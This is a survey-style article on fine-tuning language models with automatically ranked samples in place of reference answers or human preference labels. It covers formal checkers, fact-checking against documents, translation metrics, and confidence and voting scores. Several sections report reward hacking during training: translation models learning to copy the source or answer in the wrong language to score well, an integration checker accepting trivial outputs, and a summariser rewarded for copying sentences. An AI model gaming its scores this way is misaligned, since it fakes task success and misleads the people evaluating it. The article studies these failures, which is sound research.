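# Fine-tuning language models from automatically ranked samples, without reference answers or human preference labels

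## What the method does and what it replaces

Fine-tuning from automatically ranked samples trains a language model without giving it correct answers or asking people which of its responses they prefer. The model answers the same prompt several times, an automatic procedure ranks the answers, and training makes answers like the high-ranked ones more probable. Researchers have tried it on mathematics, programming, factual writing and role-play. It developed from an older practice in which people did the ranking, and it keeps most of that practice's methods.

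### Sampling, fine-tuning and the usual supervision

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the draws are. At a low temperature, the software mostly draws the most likely tokens. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different responses, some better than others. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward rather than by example) call a policy.

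Pre-training on a large body of text sets a model's initial probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training, on far less data, that shifts those probabilities towards some purpose. It needs a signal about what a good response looks like. That signal may be a reference output, a response a person wrote for the model to imitate. It may be a gold answer, a known correct result such as the final number in a maths problem, which a program can compare with the model's answer. Or it may be people's rankings of responses the model wrote. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such rankings are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

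### When people did the ranking

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern that the automatic methods copy. The researchers, at OpenAI, used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They showed paid labellers an excerpt from a book and four continuations sampled from the model. The labellers picked the most positive and happy continuation or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. The researchers used these picks to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to give its highest score to the continuation a person would pick. The policy, which is the language model being trained, then wrote two million continuations. The reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more probable. A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its distribution away from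 that of a fixed reference model, kept the text coherent. The reference model was the policy's starting point, a GPT-2 that the researchers had first fine-tuned on a collection of books.

Training on 5,000 picks was enough for labellers to prefer the final model's text to the starting model's in 88% of comparisons for the happy continuations and 86% for the descriptive ones. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would have led the training to reward copying.

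In an earlier version of the labelling, labellers rated responses from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped these ratings because two good labellers would often rank the responses in much the same order but use the scale differently, and because the ratings drifted as the policy changed. Labellers now pick one of four responses, which requires no rating scale.

Three years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same pattern on a much wider range of tasks to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate and then ranked four to nine responses at a time. They trained the reward model on every pair within a ranking, six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The ranking data covered some 33,000 prompts. People preferred responses from the smallest InstructGPT,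 with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### A scoring function in the labeller's place

The method replaces the human labeller with a scoring function, an automatic procedure that scores or ranks several responses sampled for the same prompt, called candidates. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), an early example, describes the benefit as an unlimited supply of training data, although prompts and computing time still limit it in practice.

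1. Collect prompts. No answers come with them.
2. Sample several candidates for each prompt from the policy.
3. Run the scoring function on every candidate.
4. Put the candidates for each prompt in order.
5. Update the policy so that responses like the high-ranked ones become more probable and responses like the low-ranked ones less so.
6. Go back to the prompts with the updated policy.

For example, a prompt might ask for a one-paragraph summary of a town council's report. The policy writes four candidates, A, B, C and D, and the scoring function gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. An update may use only the best and worst candidates, as a preference pair in which A is chosen and D is rejected. It may instead use all six possible pairs. A third option is to use the scores themselves, making A and B more probable because they score above the average of 0.55, and C and D less probable because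 they score below it. The policy should then produce summaries like A more often for the same prompt, so the next four candidates to be ranked may be better.

Most work in this field updates the model with one of three algorithms, which work the same way whether a person or a program ranks the responses. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), raises the expected score in small steps by removing the incentive for large ones. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, rewards each response by how far its score is above the average for its prompt.

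In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models on 12 tasks from AtCoder's heuristic contests. Programs in these contests earn points for the quality of their solutions to problems whose best solution may be unknown, such as finding a short route through many cities. For each task, the model being trained wrote 16 programs. The researchers ran them all on the same ten hidden test cases, rejected invalid outputs, and ranked the programs on each case by points. The contest rating of one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 845 to 987. The model also gained an average of 2.4 percentage points across three pass/fail coding benchmarks, though its training had included no correct solutions.

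### Why comparisons within a prompt are enough

The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt add up to one, so candidate A can gain only what other responses to that prompt lose. The update therefore has to settle which responses should gain at the expense of which others, and for that it needs the differences between them and nothing else. Rafailov and colleagues give the point a precise form. They call two scoring functions *r* and *r′* equivalent if the gap between them depends on the prompt *x* alone and not on the response *y*:

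r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences between responses and lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. Subtracting 0.5 from every score in the example gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.3, and the policy still learns the same thing. Such shifts also don't affect the loss that trained InstructGPT's reward model, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, at the average score of the labellers' demonstrations. In GRPO, a response gets credit only relative to other responses to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

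A score can therefore be useful for training even if it is useless as a measurement of quality. A score of 0.9 need not mean that A is 90% correct, or even that it is good. If summaries of a badly written report all score lower than summaries of a clearer one, comparing candidates for the same prompt cancels that difference. It does not cancel errors that vary between candidates. For example, if the scoring function gives longer summaries higher scores and A ranks first only because it is the longest of the four, the ranking is wrong and the update reinforces padding. Ranking also puts a candidate first even when all four are poor, and a tie among all four provides no training signal.

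Adding a constant to the scores is harmless, but multiplying them can matter. Lin and colleagues found that a test case whose scores span thousands of points dominates one whose scores span tens when the two are averaged. Qwen3-8B reached a contest rating of only 903 when trained on these raw averages. Ranking the programs separately on each test case, with evenly spaced rewards, removed this distortion and brought the rating to 960. Adding an extra reward for the top-ranked program brought it to 987. Only this last version improved the model on all the pass/fail benchmarks, and the gains were small, between two and three points each. Evenly spaced rewards alone left those results roughly flat.

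### What "without labels" excludes

*Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) defines label-free training as training that relies on neither ground-truth answers nor human-annotated preferences. For the council report, this means that nobody supplies a reference summary or says whether one summary is better than another.

A method can meet this definition and still depend on human work. People may write the prompt, the report to be summarized, the program that checks the summary against it, or a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. People designed the AtCoder tasks and wrote the programs that award the points. The policy has already been trained on text that people wrote, and often fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Researchers also tend to use gold answers after training to test whether the model has improved.

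Automatic scoring does not by itself make training label-free. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort methods by where the standard of judgement comes from. They argue that a program that compares each response with a gold answer still counts as human supervision of every instance, because each new task needs a new answer. They say the same of a test suite written for one particular task. By that reasoning, the original GRPO experiments used labels, because the reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from responses already sorted by whether their final answers were correct. The AtCoder scoring programs would not count as labels, because they can compare any number of new solutions without containing a correct one.

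Reward models trained on human preferences are a borderline case of ranking without human labels. The last stage of InstructGPT literally meets the condition "no labels during training", since its 31,000 prompts carried no human labels, but the reward model it used had been trained on human preferences. When such a model ranks A above B, it predicts which one earlier labellers would have chosen, although nobody has compared the two. A judge, meaning a language model prompted to grade or order candidates, can also depend on human preferences if its makers tuned it on them. Yang and colleagues therefore place reward models, rubrics and judges in a middle category, between judgements that people make afresh for each instance and scores based on something else. Success with a ranker trained on human preferences shows that people need not inspect every new candidate, but not that training could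 have done without their preferences altogether.

Some reward models are trained without human preferences. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one for text that learned from web pages, and extends the idea to models that handle images. In the text version, the chosen response is the real continuation of a passage, and the rejected responses are continuations of other passages. Such models count as label-free however well they rank responses. The paper also reports that a reward model's standing on the usual benchmarks did not predict how useful it was for picking the best of several candidates.

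### Why people want such scores, and where the scores come from

The most obvious reason to avoid human labels and reference answers is their cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists detailed human feedback, preference data, expert annotations and step-by-step reasoning traces among the scarce and expensive inputs to training. Human labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers, whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues did their own labelling task, choosing the best of four options, they agreed with each other in about 60% of cases, against 25% for random guessing. An automatic score could therefore be imperfect and still compete with human labels.

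A more ambitious reason for training without human labels or reference answers is that people cannot grade some outputs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that reliable correct answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that human labels are difficult or impossible to get for many complex tasks. But when nobody can grade the outputs, it is also hard to tell whether the score ranks them properly. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks with gold answers that researchers withhold from training.

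The scores fall into three families. Outside checks use a source such as a program, a proof checker or a document, rather than a model's opinion or confidence. Confidence and agreement scores come from the model's own behaviour, either the probabilities it gives its tokens or how many of its samples reach the same final answer. Judge scores come from a language model that grades the candidates, often against a rubric. One task can suit more than one family. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) estimates the truthfulness of each claim in a long response in two ways, from reference texts and from the model's own probabilities. In both cases, it marks the response with the higher average as the chosen one. For the council report, an outside check would compare each summary's claims with the report, a confidence score would use the probabilities of the summary's own tokens, and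 a judge would read all four summaries and rank them.

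## Scoring candidates with checks outside the model

Outside checks range from exact tests, such as running a program, to trained models that estimate how well a text matches its source. Exact tests give the most trustworthy rankings but suit few tasks. The trained models can also score summaries, biographies and translations, but they make errors that fine-tuning can amplify.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

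An antiderivative of a function f is a function whose rate of change is f. Finding one can take several techniques and failed attempts, but testing a proposed one takes only arithmetic. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) uses this difference to train small models on integration problems. Its checker picks five random points between −10 and 10 and places an interval 0.1 wide around each. On each interval, it compares the change in the candidate function from one end to the other with a close numerical estimate of the area under the original function. The candidate passes if the two numbers differ by no more than 1% on all five intervals.

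Suppose the original function is 1/(x² + 1) and one interval runs from 0.95 to 1.05. The area under the curve there is about 0.050. The candidate arctan x rises by 0.050 over the interval and passes, while ln(x² + 1) rises by 0.100 and fails. The checker uses no stored answer, so it can grade any new problem, including one a model made up.

When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B directly on ten hard integrals, its accuracy never passed 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps, probably because almost every candidate failed, and a group of candidates that all fail can't be ranked. They then generated about 500 variants of each integral, most of them meant to be easier, and trained on those instead. Accuracy on 100 test problems rose from 1% to 82%. The starting accuracy was low because they had deliberately picked problems that the untrained model could not solve.

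Early versions of the checker also accepted trivial outputs such as the integration symbol itself, presumably because an unsolved integral already has the right numerical value. The researchers added filters to reject these outputs.

Programs can also be easier to check than to write. In the AtCoder contests, finding a short route through many cities is hard, but scoring a proposed route only means adding up distances. Simonds and Yoshiyama also mention unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and Lean, a proof assistant. A person or a model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and software mechanically verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic, even when the proof took years to find.

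External checks are exact only about what they test. A program can pass every unit test and still fail on an input they don't cover. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended question.

### Counting the traffic rules a driving plan obeys

Ordinary prose has to become something formal before software can verify it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* does this for driving instructions written by Llama 2 7B:

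1. A prompt asks for the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and the model writes several responses.
2. A second prompt has the model reword each response in a fixed vocabulary of ten conditions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser turns the reworded steps into a finite-state controller, a simple machine with one state per step and conditions for moving between states.
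4. Software combines the controller with a world model, a second machine that describes how lights, cars and pedestrians can change at the junction.
5. A model checker called NuSMV, which examines every sequence of events the combined machine allows, tests it against 15 traffic rules.
6. The number of rules satisfied ranks the responses.

The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually happen. One of them is:

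□(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right)

The rule is that the vehicle must never turn right when a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. Before fine-tuning, one response had the vehicle check for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, then turn. The model checker found that this can break the rule. If the light turns red and a car arrives from the left while the vehicle is checking for pedestrians, the vehicle turns anyway. The researchers argue that a human reviewer would be unlikely to catch this.

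Every two responses to the same task can form a preference pair. With *m* responses for each of *N* tasks, this gives at most

N × m(m − 1)/2

pairs, or 60 for ten tasks with four responses each. Two responses that satisfy the same number of rules have no winner, so the real number can be lower. The researchers collected about 3,000 pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to about 90%, and the count also improved on tasks outside the training set. In Carla, a driving simulator, controllers from the fine-tuned model obeyed each of the five rules tested more often than before.

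People still supplied the tasks, the vocabulary, the traffic rules and the world model of each junction. The formal guarantee holds only if the world model includes every change that can happen at the real junction.

All these evaluations used rules from the training set of 15, so they don't show whether the instructions improved in other ways. One left-turn example suggests that they may have become worse in some respects. Before fine-tuning, the response had the vehicle wait for a green left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear. Afterwards, the response had the vehicle turn when the light was green. The new response satisfies all 15 rules, unlike the old one, but omits a sensible precaution. No rule requires a check for oncoming traffic once the left-turn light is green, so including one didn't raise the response's score.

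Counting the rules satisfied also gives every rule the same weight. Only three of the 15 rules ever require the vehicle to set off, so one that never moved would satisfy at least 12, or 80%, compared with the model's 60% before fine-tuning.

### Checking claims against documents

Software can check a biography, which has no formal rules to satisfy, by splitting it into claims and checking each one. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* tests two scorers on short biographies and answers to medical questions. Both first use GPT-3.5 to extract the separate claims in a response, such as a person's year of birth.

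The first scorer, FactScore, checks each claim in a response against the relevant Wikipedia article. A small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and the response's score is the share of its claims that are supported.

The second scorer uses the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. Software groups answers that mean the same thing. In one version, the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score is the average over its claims. This measures how consistently the model answers the question, but does not test whether the claim matches the most common answer or whether that answer is true.

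The researchers paired every two responses to a prompt and dropped ties. The 288 training prompts for biographies, with ten responses each, could give up to 12,960 pairs. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows, with FactScore counting the facts:

| Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect facts per response | Biographies: error rate | Medical answers: correct / incorrect facts per response | Medical answers: error rate |
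|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled responses, unranked | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat, tuned on human preferences | 21.4 / 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38.1% |
| Pairs ranked by documents | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
| Pairs ranked by confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |

Ranking by documents worked best on both tasks. Compared with Llama 2 Chat, it cut the error rate by 47% for biographies (the paper's abstract gives 53%) and by 50% for medical answers. Ranking by confidence also reduced errors, but in biographies it reduced correct facts too. The contrast was sharper with Llama 1. The two methods had almost the same error rate on biographies (18.8% for documents and 18.1% for confidence), but ranking by documents gave 14.5 correct facts per biography and ranking by confidence gave 9.7.

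The comparison favoured FactScore because it both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, so the researchers also asked people to check 25 responses per model against Wikipedia. For Llama 1, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical answers after training on document rankings, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the metric. But style suffered, with GPT-4 rating the document-trained model more fluent than the unranked one in only 33% of 100 comparisons, compared with 75% for the confidence-trained model. These are 2023 results from small models, and the error rates are more out of date than the contrast between the two scorers.

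### Combining weak metrics for summaries

Summaries are easier to check in one respect, because the prompt includes the source document. But the available metrics for factual consistency (agreement between summary and source) are unreliable. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) therefore combined two metrics that need little compute. SBERTScore measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to those of the source. SummaC estimates whether the source logically implies the summary's claims.

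The two metrics use different scales, so averaging their scores would require choosing weights. The researchers instead turned each metric into a vote on which of two similar summaries was better, and kept a pair only if the two votes matched. This removed 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. They trained on the remaining pairs with DPO.

The results were graded with AlignScore, a consistency metric not used for ranking. On XSUM, a set of news articles, the score of the 406-million-parameter summariser BART rose from 61.9 to 86.6. BART had already been trained on human-written summaries, so only this last stage was label-free. Newer models started higher and gained less. Llama 3.2 3B went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 82.5 to 83.2.

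In tests on Llama 3.2 with the same kind of summary pairs, ranking by SBERTScore alone lowered the model's score to 85.0, and ranking by SummaC alone raised it slightly to 86.5. Ranking by both gave 87.5, and also discarding the pairs on which the two metrics disagreed gave 88.7. Across the paper's 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing method, this filter raised AlignScore in 11 and lowered it in five.

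The newly trained models wrote more consistent summaries, but ChatGPT preferred the supervised model's summaries in seven of eight settings when Ye and colleagues asked it to compare them on informativeness, coherence and legibility as well as accuracy. Its stated reasons were mostly about detail. The newly trained models left out more of it, which reduces the risk of an inconsistency but also makes a summary less informative.

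### Translation metrics that need no reference translation

For many languages, sentences paired with good translations are scarce, while untranslated text is easier to find. Reference-free metrics can score a translation using only the source sentence and the translation itself. Like reward models trained on human preferences, these metrics still depend on earlier human work. The widely used COMET-Kiwi was trained on professional translators' ratings, and LaBSE, which measures closeness in meaning across languages, was trained on existing translations.

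Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, averaged these two scores and used GRPO to train NLLB-200, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. In the main experiment, the training data was about 1,000 English sentences with no translations. Scores on chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters and words with those in a human translation, rose in all 13 target languages, by up to 5.03 points. In a small study covering four languages, human readers could notice the large gains but not the small ones.

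Supervised training on the same sentences, with their translations, did somewhat better on average than the reference-free method after three passes through the data. The difference was negligible for several languages but clear in Arabic, where supervised training gained 1.27 points and the reference-free method gained 0.10.

Models trained on these metrics can also learn to produce wrong outputs that score well. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested MetricX, whose scores run from −25 to a best possible 0, on an English sentence meant for translation into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English paraphrase −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented ending −2.05, all close to the top of the scale. Some models trained on such scores learned to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

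Their remedy, WALAR, adds two checks. If language-identification software detects the wrong language, the candidate receives −25. Otherwise its reward is

MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

where the alignment score, between 0 and 1, falls if the translation omits source words or adds words with no counterpart in the source. This created a new weakness, because words copied from the source align very well. The researchers had to add another tool that detects and masks passages in the wrong language. They report that the resulting model beat LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, by a large margin across 1,414 language directions.

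*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar failure. Training on COMET-type scores alone made BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, fall rapidly while the reward stayed high. The model was producing vague paraphrases or copying source words. Adding BLEU to the reward fixed this, but BLEU needs a reference translation for every sentence, so training is no longer label-free.

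### When one metric both selects and grades

If developers use a metric to build a model, that metric's later scores for the model are likely to be too high. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* by training Gemma 2B four times, each time on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose one set at random and filled the other three with the examples that scored highest on COMET-Kiwi, xCOMET and MetricX respectively.

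For English to Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric. On COMET-Kiwi, the model trained on COMET-Kiwi's selection scored 73.0 and the one trained on MetricX's selection scored 72.1, while on MetricX the order was reversed. The models trained on selected data scored better than the one trained on random data on most metrics, including BLEU. Selection therefore seems to have helped, but the scores do not show which selection helped most.

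The distortion was larger when a metric selected the output directly. Pombal and colleagues had a translation model generate 20 candidates and used COMET to pick one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. At WMT24, an annual translation competition, a system that used COMET in this way came first for every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organised the next competition, warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and that human evaluation would replace it.

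The usual precaution of grading with a different metric from the one used for selection may not be enough, because many translation metrics share training data and designs, and therefore errors. In comparisons involving the COMET-assisted WMT24 system, xCOMET and MetricX matched the human ranking no better than COMET itself. The experiments did not cover training on ranked candidates, which the researchers expect to distort scores less than selecting outputs directly with a metric.

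Still, the finding affects how much we should trust other results. The chrF++ gains that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found are stronger evidence than their gains on COMET-22, which belongs to the same family as COMET-Kiwi. In the summarisation study, AlignScore and SummaC both test whether the source implies the summary, so they may also miss some of the same errors.

### Choosing a check

External checks are limited first by what they cover. FactScore needs a relevant Wikipedia article, so the factuality researchers used only people and medical conditions that had one. Translation metrics work better in some languages than others. Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested theirs on 50 sentences per language, each with six translations of known, decreasing quality. In Yoruba, LaBSE's scores followed the true order more closely than COMET-Kiwi's, with correlations of 0.94 and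 0.81 in absolute value. This kind of test takes little work and can rule out a bad score, but passing it does not guarantee that training will improve translation. The combined score ranked Arabic translations well, yet Arabic translation barely improved.

The time and money each check takes matter because training needs a score for every candidate. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes per biography, according to figures in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. The checker for integrals allows two seconds per attempt. Ye and colleagues used their own two consistency metrics instead of more accurate ones because theirs were faster to run.

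The more finely a check grades, the fewer ties it produces. Pass/fail tests produce many ties, and a count across 15 rules produces fewer. A metric with several decimal places produces almost no ties, but it may rank two equally good candidates based on noise. Ye and colleagues' filter removes some of these doubtful pairs. GRPO can also turn a tiny score difference into a large update, because it commonly divides score differences by the spread within the group. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues add a small constant to the divisor to limit this.

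The hardest part is finding out what a check doesn't measure, and published comparisons of metrics can mislead. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that a large version of COMET-Kiwi favours adequacy (how fully a translation conveys the source) over fluency. The standard WMT procedure for evaluating metrics also favours adequacy. COMET-Kiwi outperformed the researchers' version of MetricX under that procedure, but MetricX did better when they balanced the two qualities.

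A second check helps most when it measures something the first one misses. For the town council summaries, comparing each claim with the report would catch invented decisions, but a one-sentence summary could still score perfectly. A check on how many of the council's main decisions the summary covers would give that summary a lower score, though someone would first have to list the decisions or trust a model to do it.

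## Scoring candidates by the model's confidence or agreement

For many prompts, no program or document can check the answer. The scoring function can instead use the model's confidence or the agreement among its samples. Both methods rely on the model being right more often when it is confident or consistent. On questions where it isn't, confident or consistent mistakes get high scores.

### Scores from token probabilities

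A confidence score summarises the probabilities that the model gives the tokens in its vocabulary as it generates a response, so scoring adds almost no computation. All the formulas that He and colleagues compare give higher scores when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

One formula uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, p₁ and p₂, averaged over the M tokens of the final answer:

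gap = (1/M) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose an answer has two tokens. At the first position, the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, so the gap is 0.85. At the second, they have 0.40 and 0.35, so the gap is 0.05. The answer's score is the average gap, 0.45. The gap shows how close the model is to choosing a different token, which the top probability alone does not. If the top token has a probability of 0.50, the next most likely token may have 0.45, or the rest may be spread over hundreds of tokens below 0.01 each. The model is close to choosing a different token only in the first case.

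Sequence probability is the probability of the whole response:

p(first token) × p(second token) × … × p(last token)

This product shrinks with every token, so it favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.13. Averaging the tokens' log probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities, removes this automatic penalty for length.

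Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one step:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The score is the negative average entropy over the response, so confident responses score higher.

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, which would give each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V:

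self-certainty = (1/V) × Σ log[(1/V) / pᵢ]

The score is again an average over the response. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that the model would almost never choose, whereas entropy depends mostly on the likely tokens.

For a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with natural logarithms, the measures give:

| Probabilities of the three tokens | Top-two gap | Entropy | Self-certainty |
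|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 0.02 |

The first distribution is more confident by all three measures. A bigger practical difference is that the gap covers only the tokens of the final answer, while entropy and self-certainty normally cover the reasoning as well. A response can therefore score well on those two by using predictable phrases, whatever its answer.

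### Scores from agreement between samples

Majority voting compares the candidates' final answers and doesn't use token probabilities. A candidate scores 1 if its answer is the most common one among the samples and 0 otherwise. Suppose eight candidates for a maths problem end in 42, 42, 42, 42, 36, 36, 40 and 7. The four that end in 42 score 1 and the rest score 0. GRPO compares each score with the average, 0.5, so it makes the candidates ending in 42 more probable and the others less probable. If the correct answer is 36, this update penalises the only two correct candidates.

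A softer version groups candidates by meaning and scores each one by the size of its group:

score = candidates in the group ÷ all candidates

In the example, 42 scores 0.5, 36 scores 0.25, and 40 and 7 score 0.125 each. Because the groups depend on meaning, this score also works for short written answers. "The library will close" and "They are shutting the library" would belong to the same group.

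Programs can be grouped by behaviour, much as text answers are grouped by meaning. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models each write a program for each of 164 coding problems, then grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. When all four programs behaved alike, the chosen one passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time. On the 17 problems where the programs behaved differently, the chosen one passed 52.9% of the time.

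As He and colleagues point out, voting requires a way to extract and compare answers, which many tasks lack. Four summaries of the town council's report have no final answer to count, and two of them may agree about the budget but disagree about the library.

Voting and sequence probability are more closely related than they look. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, start from the chance that two responses sampled for the same prompt are identical:

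Σ p(y)²

If a model gives three possible responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that two independent samples match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If training moves the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance rises to 0.66. The same sum is the average sequence probability of a sampled response. Rewarding sequence probability therefore trains the model to produce matching samples more often, as voting does, but without extracting the answers.

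Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models for 10 or 20 steps on questions from a 2024 maths competition, with 16 samples per question. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 51.4% to 72.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 62.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 19.2% to 15.8%. GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

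These gains are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report that the original models often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so some of the gains may have come from producing usable answers rather than from better reasoning. They also recommend adding a small constant, such as 0.1, to each response's probability before using it as a training weight. A 300-token response whose tokens average a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.0000002, so the constant would make up almost all of its weight. The 16 samples would then count about equally, however confident the model was in each.

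### Reinforcement learning from self-feedback

The top-two gap had a more detailed test from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. Their method, RLSF, has six steps:

1. For each question, take the ten most probable first tokens and begin one candidate with each.
2. Complete every candidate by always choosing the most probable next token.
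3. To find a candidate's answer, append "So the answer is" and let the model continue. Then search the candidate for the text it produces.
4. Average the top-two gap over the tokens of that answer.
5. Rank the ten candidates by their average gap and form preference pairs.
6. Train a reward model on the pairs and optimise the policy against it with PPO, or train the policy on the pairs directly with DPO.

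The different first tokens matter because earlier work found that some openings lead a model to reason step by step without being told to, and that the model is then more confident in its final answer. A developer could use this without training the model, by generating ten candidates for every question and keeping the one with the largest gap. RLSF is meant to give the same benefit from a single response.

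Van Niekerk and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are correct. A band with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has an error of 30 points. The final figure averages the bands, giving more weight to those with more answers, and lower is better. The tests were two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and MultiArith) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy). Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error, in per cent:

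| Model and test | Before training | Best of ten by gap, no training | RLSF with DPO | RLSF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.67 / 42.86 | 58.52 / 41.46 | 50.73 / 38.15 | 58.62 / 41.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.44 / 20.75 | 77.77 / 22.22 | 71.62 / 25.12 | 78.06 / 18.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.57 / 12.24 | 89.18 / 10.94 | 84.74 / 17.43 | 88.14 / 12.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.12 / 7.43 | 99.01 / 4.12 | 96.13 / 10.52 | 98.83 / 7.81 |
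| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46 / 25.12 | 58.91 / 23.11 | 59.79 / 30.91 | 61.13 / 19.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 96.96 / 16.12 | 96.28 / 3.03 | 97.05 / 18.83 | 97.04 / 5.12 |

With PPO, accuracy rose in five of the six settings, and rose most where it had started lowest. It fell slightly for Qwen on MultiArith. Calibration improved in four settings and became slightly worse for Gemma on both arithmetic tests.

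DPO did much worse than PPO. It lowered accuracy on every arithmetic test, and although it raised accuracy on both multiple-choice tests, it made calibration worse on those and in five of the six settings overall. Both algorithms learned from rankings by the same score, so a score that works with one algorithm may not work with another. Part of the difference may come from a discount in PPO that makes the reward at the end of a long response count for less. Without the discount, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy under PPO was 87.13%, still more than two points above its accuracy under DPO.

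Qwen's results also need some caution because it started more than 30 points below the much smaller Gemma on GSM8K. That low score may reflect how Qwen finished or formatted its answers as well as its arithmetic ability.

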